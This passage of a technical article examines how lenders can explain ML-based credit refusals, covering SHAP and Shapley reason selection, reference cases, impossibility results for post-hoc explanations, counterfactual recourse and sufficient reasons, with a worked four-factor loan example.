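Complex models have improved quickly, though. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports TabArena results for 99 methods on 51 datasets. The top-rated method, Kumo-Tabular, is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a large collection of tables so that it can make predictions on a new table without further training. Its rating is 1,957, compared with 1,411 for LightGBM, a standard method that combines many trees, and 1,254 for the EBM. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point gap corresponds to winning 91% of comparisons,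 so Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets.

Cheng and colleagues also report that, on average across datasets, the best method's error was 21% lower than the EBM's, 17% lower than LightGBM's and 4% lower than Kumo-Tabular's. Choosing an EBM therefore gives up little accuracy compared with LightGBM but noticeably more compared with the newest models. The credit figures in the table predate Kumo-Tabular, so a lender should repeat the comparison on its own data. It should also try several readable models. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs did best overall across 216 datasets, but for yes-or-no predictions the researchers could not reliably rank most of the others or tell from a dataset's characteristics which would do best.

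Some researchers are trying to make the new models easier to interpret. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one whose predictions are weighted averages of the outcomes of past cases. Its accuracy was within 0.2% of that of a comparable black-box model on 55 datasets. A lender could see which past borrowers counted most in a refusal. But a neural network still computes which borrowers are similar, so the applicant would not learn why it matched them with people who defaulted.

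For text and images, a readable model is much harder to find. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular bird species, and were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. Brom and Weigang (2026) found in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that making a text classifier exactly additive lowered its accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

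In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that Rudin's choice no longer exists in many areas because one "cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". He proposes having a language model read an application for benefits and extract facts such as income and residency, then having a readable probability model designed by experts assess eligibility. People could inspect the second step, but the language model could still misread the application. Leonelli calls the translation from text to facts an unsolved problem, and he has not measured how accurate the whole system would be.

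### When a post-hoc explanation tells the recipient anything

Suppose the lender chooses a complex model and gives the applicant a correctly calculated post-hoc explanation. The applicant will probably use it to guess how the model would treat other cases, such as their own application next year. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that explanations from several popular methods may not support any conclusion about other cases.

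One definition of an informative explanation starts with all the models that the recipient considers possible. Learning the applicant's score rules out every model that would have given a different score, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if it also narrows what the model could do on other cases. More precisely, for a large enough random sample of other cases, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a combination of predictions that the score alone allowed. An explanation that just repeated the score would be perfectly faithful but uninformative.

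A gradient is the slope of the score at the applicant's exact values. It might show how fast the score rises with utilisation. If the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable (roughly, smooth), they can't infer anything from the gradient about the model's predictions for other cases in the sample. Anyone could bend a smooth model in a tiny region around the applicant to give it any slope there, without changing the score of the applicant or of any other case in the sample.

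A counterfactual explanation gives the model's outcome for one other set of inputs, for instance that the lender would have approved the loan at 30% utilisation. A smooth model with no other restrictions can approve the loan at 30% and still produce any outcome at 29%, so an applicant who paid off slightly more than was needed to reach 30% would have no guarantee of approval.

SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, assigns each input a share of the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. These shares, called SHAP values, depend only on that average and on the model's scores for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as the same income. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each sampled case in its own endpoint, small enough to exclude any case that shares a value with the applicant. The tree can then give the sampled cases any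 scores without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

An anchor is a rule describing cases to which the model usually gives the same outcome, such as "the model refuses 95% of applicants with a delinquency and many inquiries". A decision tree of unlimited depth can place any finite list of cases among the 5% of exceptions. Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem, because the proofs extend to any finite number of them (for anchors, if the rules do not overlap).

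Even an exact explanation of one decision can fail to show how the model would treat slightly different inputs. For an additive model, SHAP recovers each term's contribution relative to its average. But if the terms are trees of unlimited depth, the contribution at 84% utilisation can't be inferred from the contribution at 85%. The lender can solve this by publishing the whole curve for each term, which is practical for an additive model but rarely possible for a black box.

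### What the lender can publish

Günther and colleagues also show that explanations become informative when the recipient knows the model is simple enough. The lender could therefore publish a limit on the model's complexity with the explanation.

| Explanation | Limit that makes it informative | What the lender could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Small slopes and small curvature | The greatest rate at which the score can change, and at which its slope can change |
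| Counterfactual | A shallow tree, or a Lipschitz bound (a cap on how fast the score can change) | The tree's depth, or the bound and the score at the counterfactual |
| SHAP values | A shallow tree | The tree's depth |
| Anchor | A shallow tree | The tree's depth |

For gradients, the model's curvature must be limited so that the slope stays similar for some distance around the applicant. If only the slope is limited, it could still change abruptly right next to them. Shallow trees work because they can output only a few different values. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight, so once the explanation has fixed some of them, the tree has less freedom to fit other cases.

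A Lipschitz bound could give the applicant a usable margin. Suppose the lender's model gives the counterfactual at 30% utilisation a score of −0.5, and the score can change by at most 0.05 per percentage point of utilisation. The score then stays below 0 for any utilisation between 20% and 40%, so the applicant would get the loan anywhere in that range if nothing else changed.

Two kinds of explanation are informative however complex the model is. If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest one, every closer case has the same outcome as the applicant. If an anchor has no exceptions, everyone it covers gets the same outcome. In practice, though, programs usually search for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest.

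The limits must be tight to be of much use. If a model adds up 500 trees of depth 3, its score could take up to 8<sup>500</sup> different values, so publishing the depth of each tree would tell the applicant very little. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, which an explanation meets even if it only restricts the model in a tiny region around the applicant.

### What the impossibility results leave open

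An earlier theorem concerns whether raising or lowering a particular input would help, a narrower question that matters to many applicants. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attributions that are complete and linear. Attributions are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output, and linear if they treat each input separately when the model does. SHAP and integrated gradients, another common method, have both properties.

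"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves that for a rich class of models, such as reasonably complex neural networks, any attribution value is compatible with any model behaviour near the case being explained. Two models could give card utilisation the same SHAP value even though paying down the card lowers the risk score in one and raises it in the other. A person who relies on the attribution alone therefore has no guarantee of predicting the direction of the effect better than by random guessing. If their test detects 80% of the models in which increasing an input raises the score, it may also give a false alarm for at least 80% of those in which it does not.

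To test whether the problem also occurs outside contrived models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all tests. Simpler methods, including gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data. The experiment used only 20 cases per network, but it suggests the problem occurs in practice.

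Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Günther and colleagues seem to contradict this, but they assume that the recipient does not know how small the changes must be. Their result also covers counterfactuals and anchors, and it applies to predictions for any other case, not just cases near the applicant.

Both results concern what an explanation can guarantee when the recipient knows little about the model. They do not show that a particular explanation is wrong, and someone with good reason to think the model is fairly smooth may still draw sensible, if uncertain, conclusions. They also do not rule out explanations that avoid giving each input a single number. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual inputs fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that attributions to whole groups can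 succeed. In the loan example, the lender could report 4 points for short history and high utilisation together.

The lender can also test changes directly, since it has the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that running a model enough times can answer questions that attributions cannot, if there is a limit on how fast its output changes. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs detected over 90% of the models that were sensitive to small changes, with no false alarms. The loan example has only four yes-or-no factors, so the lender can run all 16 combinations and see which changes would reverse the refusal. The number of runs needed to check every combination grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so for a model with dozens of continuous inputs, the lender has to decide which changes are worth testing.

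## Selecting reasons from feature attributions

In the loan example, the lender can run its model on all 16 combinations of the four factors, but a refusal notice has room for only a few principal reasons. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe a procedure they developed at the US bank Wells Fargo for choosing these reasons. The lender groups related inputs into factors and chooses a reference case that it would approve. It then divides the difference between the applicant's score and the reference case's score among the factors, ranks the factors by their shares, and writes out the top few as reasons.

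### Grouping inputs into factors

Credit models often contain several measures of the same thing. Nair and colleagues simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten inputs, three of which measured late payments. For one applicant, with a predicted 86% chance of default, the number of accounts 30 days late made up 31% of the difference from the reference case. The amount past due made up 29%, the age of the credit file 26.5% and the number of accounts 60 days late 17%. A notice with two reasons would have listed late payments twice and left out the age of the file. When they grouped the inputs first, late payments made up 76% and file age 30%, with small offsets from other factors.

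Grouping also keeps the comparisons realistic. Card utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so a calculation that changes utilisation but not the balance or the limit produces an impossible record. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) therefore treats the three as one factor. The drawback is that a large contribution from the group does not show whether the applicant's balance was too high or their limit too low.

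The lender has to group the inputs before it calculates their contributions, because adding up separate contributions afterwards can give a different answer. Suppose three inputs add 6 points to a score, but only when all three are present. Treated separately, each input gets 2 points, so the first two add up to 4. If the lender groups those two beforehand, the group gets 3 points and the third input gets the other 3.

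### Computing the contributions

Nair and colleagues divide the score difference with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Start with the reference case and switch its factors to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. A factor's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

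φ<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here K is the number of factors, and S ranges over every set of factors that excludes k. The term v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference case's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in S come before k.

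In the loan example, switching to a short history adds 4 points if utilisation is already high and nothing otherwise. High utilisation comes before the short history in half of the orders, so its average is 2 points for the short history. High utilisation also gets 2, by the same reasoning. The delinquency always adds 3 and the inquiries always add 2.5, so the four values sum to the full difference of 9.5.

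| Factor | Shapley value | Score if only this factor is corrected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past delinquency | 3 | 0.5 | Refused |
| Many recent inquiries | 2.5 | 1 | Refused |
| Short history | 2 | −0.5 | Approved |
| High utilisation | 2 | −0.5 | Approved |

A notice with two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. Correcting either of them alone would not get the applicant the loan, but correcting either of the two omitted factors would. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the card company had misreported the utilisation, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that figure.

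Shanklin and colleagues examine what the Wells Fargo procedure implies about the model. One could replace random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, and record each time how far the score falls and what fraction of the notice's reasons the group included. With a suitable weighting of the groups, the procedure selects the notice for which these two quantities are most strongly correlated. This correlation is a reasonable way to define faithfulness, but they ask whether it suits the purpose of a refusal notice.

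Splitting the 4 points avoids counting the same effect twice, which supports using Shapley values. But US law requires the principal reasons, not each factor's share of responsibility. One purpose of the notice is to help applicants find errors and improve their applications, which favours naming the factors whose correction would help most.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail, because it can miss joint effects. Suppose the model added 4 points if the history was short or the utilisation was high, and the applicant had both. Correcting either one alone would leave the 4 points in place, so both factors would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the treatment of joint effects open. The lender could avoid the problem by treating history and utilisation as one factor, which would then rank first, but it would need to know about the joint effect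 before grouping the factors.

### Choosing the reference case

Changing the reference case can completely change the reasons. The table below repeats the calculation for three reference cases, assuming all 16 combinations of factors are equally common among applicants. Where a reference case includes several applicants, the values are averages over them.

| Reference case | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Largest contributions |
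|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant (score −6) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| All applicants (average score −2.25) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | Three-way tie |
| Approved applicants nearest the threshold (score −0.5) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | History, utilisation |

The approved applicants nearest the threshold all have a delinquency and many inquiries. These two factors contribute nothing because they cannot explain why the lender approved those applicants and refused this one.

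US law permits more than one of these choices. The official interpretation of Regulation B, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, gives two example methods. In the first, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the passing minimum. The second uses the average of all applicants instead. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. Both example methods depend on each factor having its own score, as in a traditional scorecard. Shapley values can supply such scores for a model with joint effects, although the interpretation does not mention them.

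Nair and colleagues do not recommend a particular reference case. Their illustration uses the 75th percentile of each input, which gives a 1.6% risk of default when the lender's limit is 25%. They also discuss using the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant, which would show the smallest change needed. But the boundary is an estimate, and a lender might find it hard to explain to customers why it compared each of them with a different case. A third option is the closest point the applicant can reach by changing only the inputs within their control.

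Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice supports a reference case near the threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and applicants who want to improve need to know where they fell short of qualifying, not how they differ from an excellent borrower. The CFPB's first example also supports this choice. In the loan example, it also has the advantage of identifying the two factors whose correction would lead to approval.

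A lender that compares refused applicants with those near the approval threshold must still choose which of them to use. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or because the model treated them as most similar to the refused applicant. The leading reason differed between the two versions for 32% of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less, since replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

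One refused applicant had an account at least 90 days late and was using 53% of their card limit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payments contributed 1.87 points and card use contributed slightly less than zero, because that group's average card use was also 53%. Everyone in the similar group had late payments too, but their average card use was only 27%. When the applicant was compared with that group, card use contributed 1.14 points and late payments 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov selected this applicant because the change in contributions between the two comparisons was especially large.

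The random group is closer to the CFPB's first example, which averages over applicants who narrowly passed without selecting the most similar ones. A lender could defend either, but it should choose one before it sees the results.

The choice of units can also change the reasons a notice gives. Nair and colleagues prefer to explain log-odds because lenders usually fit their models on that scale. If the lender in the loan example instead divided up the probability of default, using the strong applicant as the reference case, history and utilisation would each contribute about 26 percentage points, the delinquency 24 and the inquiries 20. The notice would then name history and utilisation, even though the model and the reference case had not changed.

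### Filling in the missing inputs

When the reference is a whole population, the calculation must fill in values for the factors it has not yet switched to the applicant's. One method draws these values independently of the applicant's other inputs, which can produce unrealistic records, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year credit history. Nair and colleagues warn that a model is unreliable for cases unlike its training data.

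The alternative draws the missing values from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs already switched. The records are then realistic, but an input can get credit for another input's effect. Suppose delinquencies and inquiries always occurred together, and the model added 5.5 points for a delinquency and ignored inquiries. The inquiries would reveal the delinquency, so this method would split the credit equally between them.

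Sudjianto and Burakov found a similar effect when they measured how much each factor reveals about default. They removed instalment debt from the formula that generated the defaults, so it no longer directly affected them. Its average contribution among refused applicants, calculated by the second method, fell only from 0.129 to 0.116. Nearly all of the original contribution had come from the association between instalment debt and other signs of financial stress.

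For a refusal notice, independent replacement seems safer, since the CFPB requires the reasons to relate only to factors "actually scored in the system". The second method is better suited to showing what a piece of information reveals about the applicant's risk. Grouping strongly correlated inputs reduces the conflict, because the calculation then replaces them together.

### LIME and integrated gradients

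LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near the applicant with a linear one. It creates many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. LIME therefore assumes the original model is roughly linear near the applicant, and someone has to decide how far "near" extends.

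That decision can change the reasons in the loan example. If LIME uses only the original application and the four copies that differ from it in one factor, history and utilisation each get 4 points, the delinquency 3 and the inquiries 2.5. The total is 13.5 points, but the applicant and the reference case differ by only 9.5. If LIME gives equal weight to all 16 combinations, history and utilisation get 2 points each, and the delinquency and the inquiries rank highest. Nair and colleagues consider LIME unsuitable for comparing a refused applicant with an approved one when the two are far apart, because a linear model may not fit the whole distance between them.

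Integrated gradients is a method for models with smooth outputs, such as neural networks. It moves in a straight line from the reference case to the applicant, and at each point measures how fast the score changes with each input. An input's attribution is the average of these rates along the line, multiplied by the total change in that input:

IG<sub>k</sub> = (x<sub>k</sub> − r<sub>k</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂f(r + t(x − r))/∂x<sub>k</sub> dt

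Here x is the applicant, r is the reference case and f is the score. The method assumes that the model's behaviour between r and x is meaningful, which is doubtful when an input can only be yes or no.

Suppose a network represents the joint effect in the loan example as 4hu, where h is 1 for a short history and 0 otherwise, and u is defined the same way for high utilisation. Integrated gradients gives each factor 2 points. A second network that uses 4h²u would give every real applicant the same score as the first, because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1, but the short history would get 2.67 points and high utilisation 1.33. The delinquency has 3 points and the inquiries have 2.5, so the short history would replace the inquiries as the second leading reason.

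Different methods can give different explanations for the same model and case. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) credits Krishna and colleagues with naming this the "disagreement problem" and measuring how the explanations diverge. A lender cannot settle such a disagreement by going with the majority of methods, because they answer different questions. It has to decide which question the notice should answer.

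*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* rates SHAP, which uses Shapley values, well above LIME. For stability, SHAP gets 4 out of 5 and LIME gets 1. These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements. ChatGPT produced initial estimates, and the researchers revised them after reviewing the literature. SHAP's high ratings for faithfulness apply only to exact Shapley values, which many lenders do not compute.

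### When repeating the calculation changes the reasons

An exact calculation against a single reference case requires one model run for every combination of factors. With 20 factors that is about a million runs, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable. Programs that compute SHAP values for larger models usually save time by sampling the combinations and the reference people, so running the program again can give different values.

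Hwang and colleagues studied how much the answers differ by explaining the same predictions repeatedly, each time drawing a new set of 100 reference cases, a number common in SHAP tutorials. In one example from a German credit dataset, a model confidently rejected an applicant. The top three factors were the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in the second.

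This example is extreme, but the study found substantial disagreement across several datasets and model types, including for confident predictions. It also found that a common way of checking stability can miss the problem. A lender might find that attribution values change only slightly between runs, but if several factors have similar values, slight changes are enough to alter their order, which is all the applicant sees.

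More sophisticated sampling did not remove the disagreement. Summarising the reference cases as a few typical clusters made repeated runs more consistent, but the results could differ sharply from those obtained with the full dataset. Fixing the random seed (the number that determines the random draws) would give the lender the same reasons every time, but the lender would not know whether another seed would have produced different ones. Using more reference cases helps, but it is slow. For one credit dataset, explaining 9,000 cases once with 100 reference cases took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

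Retraining a model can also change its feature attributions. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the same 30,000 credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. Their overall rankings of inputs were similar for the most and least important inputs but varied in the middle. These rankings were totals over many customers, so they do not show how often an individual's reasons would change.

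Correlated inputs make rankings especially unstable, because a model can rely on either of two inputs that carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of income and the debt-to-income ratio in a credit model. The paper proves that when inputs are correlated, a ranking cannot do all three of these: order every input, be faithful to a single model and stay stable under retraining. In a single model's ranking, two such inputs can swap places in up to half of retrainings.

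The flips may matter less when a lender groups its inputs. Sudjianto and Burakov compared three programs for building models out of many trees, using grouped factors and the same reference applicants. The two alternatives gave the same leading reason as the original for 94% to 97% of refused applicants. This is only one simulation, but it suggests that much of the instability is in which of several related inputs is credited, and a lender doesn't have to choose between them if its notice names the whole group.

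Another response is to average over many calculations. *RoSHAP* (2026) resamples the data repeatedly, estimates the distribution of each input's SHAP values, and favours inputs that are consistently important. This helps in choosing which inputs to include in a model. It is less suitable for explaining a refusal if the average includes models the lender never used, because only one model refused the applicant. Averaging repeated explanations of that one model avoids this problem.

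A lender with few enough factors should therefore compute the values exactly. A lender that has to sample can repeat the calculation and check whether the same reasons rank highest each time. If the fourth and fifth factors keep swapping, the notice could reasonably list only the top three. If the first reason keeps changing, the lender does not yet have an explanation to send.

### Putting the reasons into words

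Once the lender has ranked the factors, it leaves out those that counted in the applicant's favour and puts the largest adverse ones into plain phrases. The CFPB adds two requirements. If a rule automatically refuses anyone with, say, a bankruptcy, the lender has to name that factor. And a lender that uses a credit bureau's score cannot meet its duty to give reasons just by passing on the key factors that lowered the score.

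The CFPB lets a notice say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This wording can mislead when a model behaves unexpectedly. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the applicant with the late account had a credit file more than 24 years old. Compared with the random group of narrowly passing applicants, the file's age was the second-largest adverse factor, at 0.40 points, because the researchers had designed the simulation so that young files were less risky at high utilisation. A notice listing "length of credit history" would have been accurate, but the applicant would almost certainly have concluded that their history was too short.

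Nair and colleagues would prevent this when building the model. They argue that if experts expect default risk to fall as a credit file ages, the lender should force the model to follow that pattern everywhere. This did not reduce accuracy in their simulated data, where the constrained neural network had an AUC of 0.797 on new cases and the unconstrained one had 0.787.

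## Giving counterfactuals and decision rules

Many refused applicants mainly want to know what would have got them the loan. A counterfactual explanation gives them that information, whereas an attribution divides up their score. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses someone with an income of £30,000 but would have approved them at £45,000. The lender can find counterfactuals by running its model on altered applications, so it does not have to describe the model's inner workings.

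### Searching for the nearest approval

The search looks for inputs x′ that are as close as possible to the applicant's inputs x and that receive a target score y′. Wachter and colleagues write it as:

arg min<sub>x′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here f is the model's score. The first term penalises missing the target, and d measures the distance between x′ and x. The program solves for x′ repeatedly, raising the weight λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance, the paper suggests:

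d(x, x′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

MAD<sub>k</sub> is the median absolute deviation of input k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. If this gap is £10,000 for income and 20 percentage points for card utilisation, a £5,000 rise in income counts as much as a 10-point fall in utilisation. Minimising this distance also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

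A poor choice of distance can produce absurd counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With an ordinary squared distance, the search for counterfactuals produced values such as −0.4 for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. When they allowed only 0 or 1, the search gave one student a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the suggested distance, it kept the earlier grades the same and changed the exam score.

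The loan example has only yes-or-no factors, so the distance can be the number of factors changed. Correcting either the short history or the high utilisation brings the score to −0.5 and leads to approval, so the applicant has two equally near counterfactuals. A third, more distant one is to correct both the delinquency and the inquiries, which brings the score to −2. With a strong applicant as the reference case, the attribution-based notice would name only the delinquency and the inquiries, and correcting just one of them would not lead to approval.

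In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often this happens with a logistic regression model trained on real home equity lending data. Among the people the model refused, 41.0% could get approval by changing a single input, 36.8% had to change several together, and 22.2% could not get approval by any allowed change. The researchers then wrote each person a notice listing the four inputs with the largest SHAP values. In 77.3% of the notices, none of the four could reverse the refusal on its own.

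Much of this was unavoidable, since 59% of the applicants had no such input to name. But the figures also imply that about 45% of the applicants who had one were not told about it. Leaving out inputs that nobody can change, such as age, helped only a little. The results varied between datasets and models. For a model that combined many trees, 53.1% of refused applicants in the home equity data had no route to approval.

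### Making the advice usable

Without further constraints, the search may return a counterfactual in which the applicant is younger. Cheon and colleagues describe how a lender can turn common sense into constraints. For example, applicants cannot change their age at will, and the number of late payments must be a whole number. Someone without a savings account cannot have a savings balance, and an account history cannot grow by three years unless its owner also ages by three years.

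The advice also has to specify the size and direction of the change. One applicant in the study was using 99% of their credit limit. The model would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get the loan only by earning at least $581 less. Such advice would be faithful to the model, but it suggests that the lender should fix the model before sending the advice to anyone.

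Changing one input often changes others. For example, an applicant who closes an unused card also reduces their total credit limit, which raises their utilisation. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) shows that acting on the nearest counterfactual can therefore take needless effort or be impossible. It proposes searching instead for the action that takes the least effort, accounting for that action's effects on other inputs. But Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can guarantee the result of an action without the true equations that link the inputs. Lenders rarely have these equations, so the paper proposes choosing actions that are likely to succeed.

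The nearest change may also be hard for a particular person. A parent with no childcare may be unable to work the extra hours needed for a higher income, but could use their credit card less. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) studied a similar problem in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. Participants acted as career counsellors and chose courses for students whom an algorithm had rejected for an internship. The algorithm did not account for when the courses ran.

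Participants who saw one counterfactual succeeded about as often as those who saw a plain list of the main reasons, but their plans took more semesters when the recommended courses fitted the timetable badly. Showing two counterfactuals raised the success rate, though the plans still took longer than those made with the list. A lender should therefore offer several alternatives and could reasonably include the main reasons as well.

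Wachter and colleagues find alternative counterfactuals by starting the search from different random points. The program DiCE searches for a varied set at once. The expert ratings in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* give DiCE only 1 out of 5 for stability, partly because it also starts at random. When counterfactuals are used as advice, it matters less if two runs give different answers, provided that each answer works.

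For people who can do nothing to get approved, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and alerting the developers or a regulator. Alerting them is sensible, but a US lender still has to give reasons. The applicant may also need those reasons to find a mistake in an input they cannot change, such as a wrongly recorded age.

### When the advice stops working

Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant who follows the advice may face a different model when they reapply. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) tests whether the advice still works, using a German credit dataset that has an original and a corrected version. The researchers trained a model on the original, generated counterfactuals for the people it refused, and retrained it on the corrected version. With the search method of Wachter and colleagues, the new model refused 4% of the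 counterfactuals for logistic regression, 24% for boosted trees and 37% for a random forest. For one other type of model, it refused 0% of the counterfactuals from this method and 100% of those from another.

Rawal and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that smaller changes are more likely to fail once the model changes. A search for the nearest approval stops just past the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can reverse the approval. Suppose retraining raises the starting score in the loan example from −6 to −5.4. An applicant who lowered their utilisation now scores 0.1 and is refused again, while one who corrected both the delinquency and the inquiries scores −1.4 and gets the loan.

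The lender could offer only counterfactuals that score below, say, −1, but applicants would then have to do more. Or it could promise to judge reapplications by the old model for a year, which shifts the risk from the applicant to the lender.

Retraining is a bigger problem when the advice improves the score without making people more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts. Similarly, an applicant could lower their utilisation by moving card debt to a lender that does not report it. If many people did this, low utilisation would become a weaker sign that someone will repay, so a retrained model would give it less weight and the advice would become less effective.

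König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compared three kinds of advice under these conditions. Each picks the cheapest option that meets a different requirement:

| Advice | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The model approves the new inputs |
| Causal recourse | After the action and its knock-on effects, the model is likely to approve |
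| Improvement-focused recourse | After the action, the person is likely to be truly qualified |

The third kind comes from *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022). In a test on college admissions, the 2025 study retrained the model on data that included people who had followed the advice. Their acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for the first two kinds and did not change for the third. The researchers had deliberately made it easier to change a symptom of being qualified than a cause, so the test shows how badly advice can fail when gaming is easy but doesn't measure how often it fails in practice.

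Avasarala and colleagues change the model as well as the advice. They look for a model that stays the same when the lender retrains it on people who have followed its recommendations. With Taiwanese credit card data, repeated retraining reached such a model within a few rounds, but with partly synthetic loan data it failed to settle when people responded strongly to the advice. This approach and improvement-focused recourse both require knowing which inputs affect repayment, which is much harder to establish than which inputs predict it.

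### Rules that usually hold

A decision rule gives conditions that were enough to produce the refusal, whereas a counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed it. An anchor is a decision rule that may have exceptions. Günther and colleagues define an anchor's coverage as the probability that a random case satisfies the rule. Its precision is the probability that a case satisfying the rule gets the same decision as the applicant. The table gives both for three rules in the loan example, assuming that all 16 combinations of factors are equally common.

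| Rule for refusal | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and many inquiries | 25% | 25% |
| Short history and high utilisation | 25% | 75% |
| Short history, high utilisation and delinquency | 12.5% | 100% |

The first rule uses the two reasons from the attribution-based notice, but the lender approves three-quarters of the people the rule covers. The third rule has no exceptions but covers half as many people as the second. These figures depend on the population. If everyone with a short history and high utilisation also had many inquiries, the second rule would have a precision of 100%.

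The anchors program estimates a rule's precision by randomly altering the application and running the model on the altered versions. It does more of these tests on the rules that look most promising. Because the alterations are random, running the program twice can produce different rules for the same applicant. In the same expert ratings, anchors score 5 out of 5 for using few inputs but 1 for stability.

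### Reasons with a guarantee

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values for the applicant fix the decision, whatever the other inputs are. It is minimal if removing any input would break this guarantee. The loan refusal has two minimal sufficient reasons. The first is a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency, which together give a score of at least 1. The second is a short history, high utilisation and many inquiries, which give a score of at least 0.5. A short history and high utilisation are not enough by themselves, because an applicant with both but without a delinquency or many inquiries scores −2.

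A program can find a minimal set by starting with all the inputs fixed and releasing them one at a time. After each release, a solver searches for values of the released inputs that would lead to approval. If the solver finds some, the program fixes that last input again. If the solver proves that none exist, the input stays released. In the loan example, the program has to keep the history and the utilisation fixed. If it tries the delinquency before the inquiries, it can release the delinquency but must keep the inquiries. If it tries the inquiries first, it keeps the delinquency instead.

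The solver treats the model as a set of mathematical constraints and covers all possible values at once, whereas the anchors program tests only a sample of them. This is easy for an additive model without joint terms, where the solver can set each released input to its most favourable value and add up the score. For a single decision tree, it only has to check the endpoints that are still reachable. With hundreds of trees or a neural network, the inputs can interact in so many ways that a single check may take a very long time, and a model with 40 inputs needs about 40 checks.

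Recent work has made these guarantees more practical for neural networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the checks by starting with a simplified network and adding detail only as needed. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits on how far the output can move and uses them to discard irrelevant inputs without testing them in a particular order. On medium to large networks, FAME ran faster and gave shorter explanations than an earlier method, VERIX+.

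There is still a trade-off between time and the explanation's length. FAME uses conservative limits, so it may keep inputs that an exact check would remove. Boumazouza and colleagues estimate how many by searching for altered inputs that actually change the decision, and they can then run VERIX+ to shorten the list.

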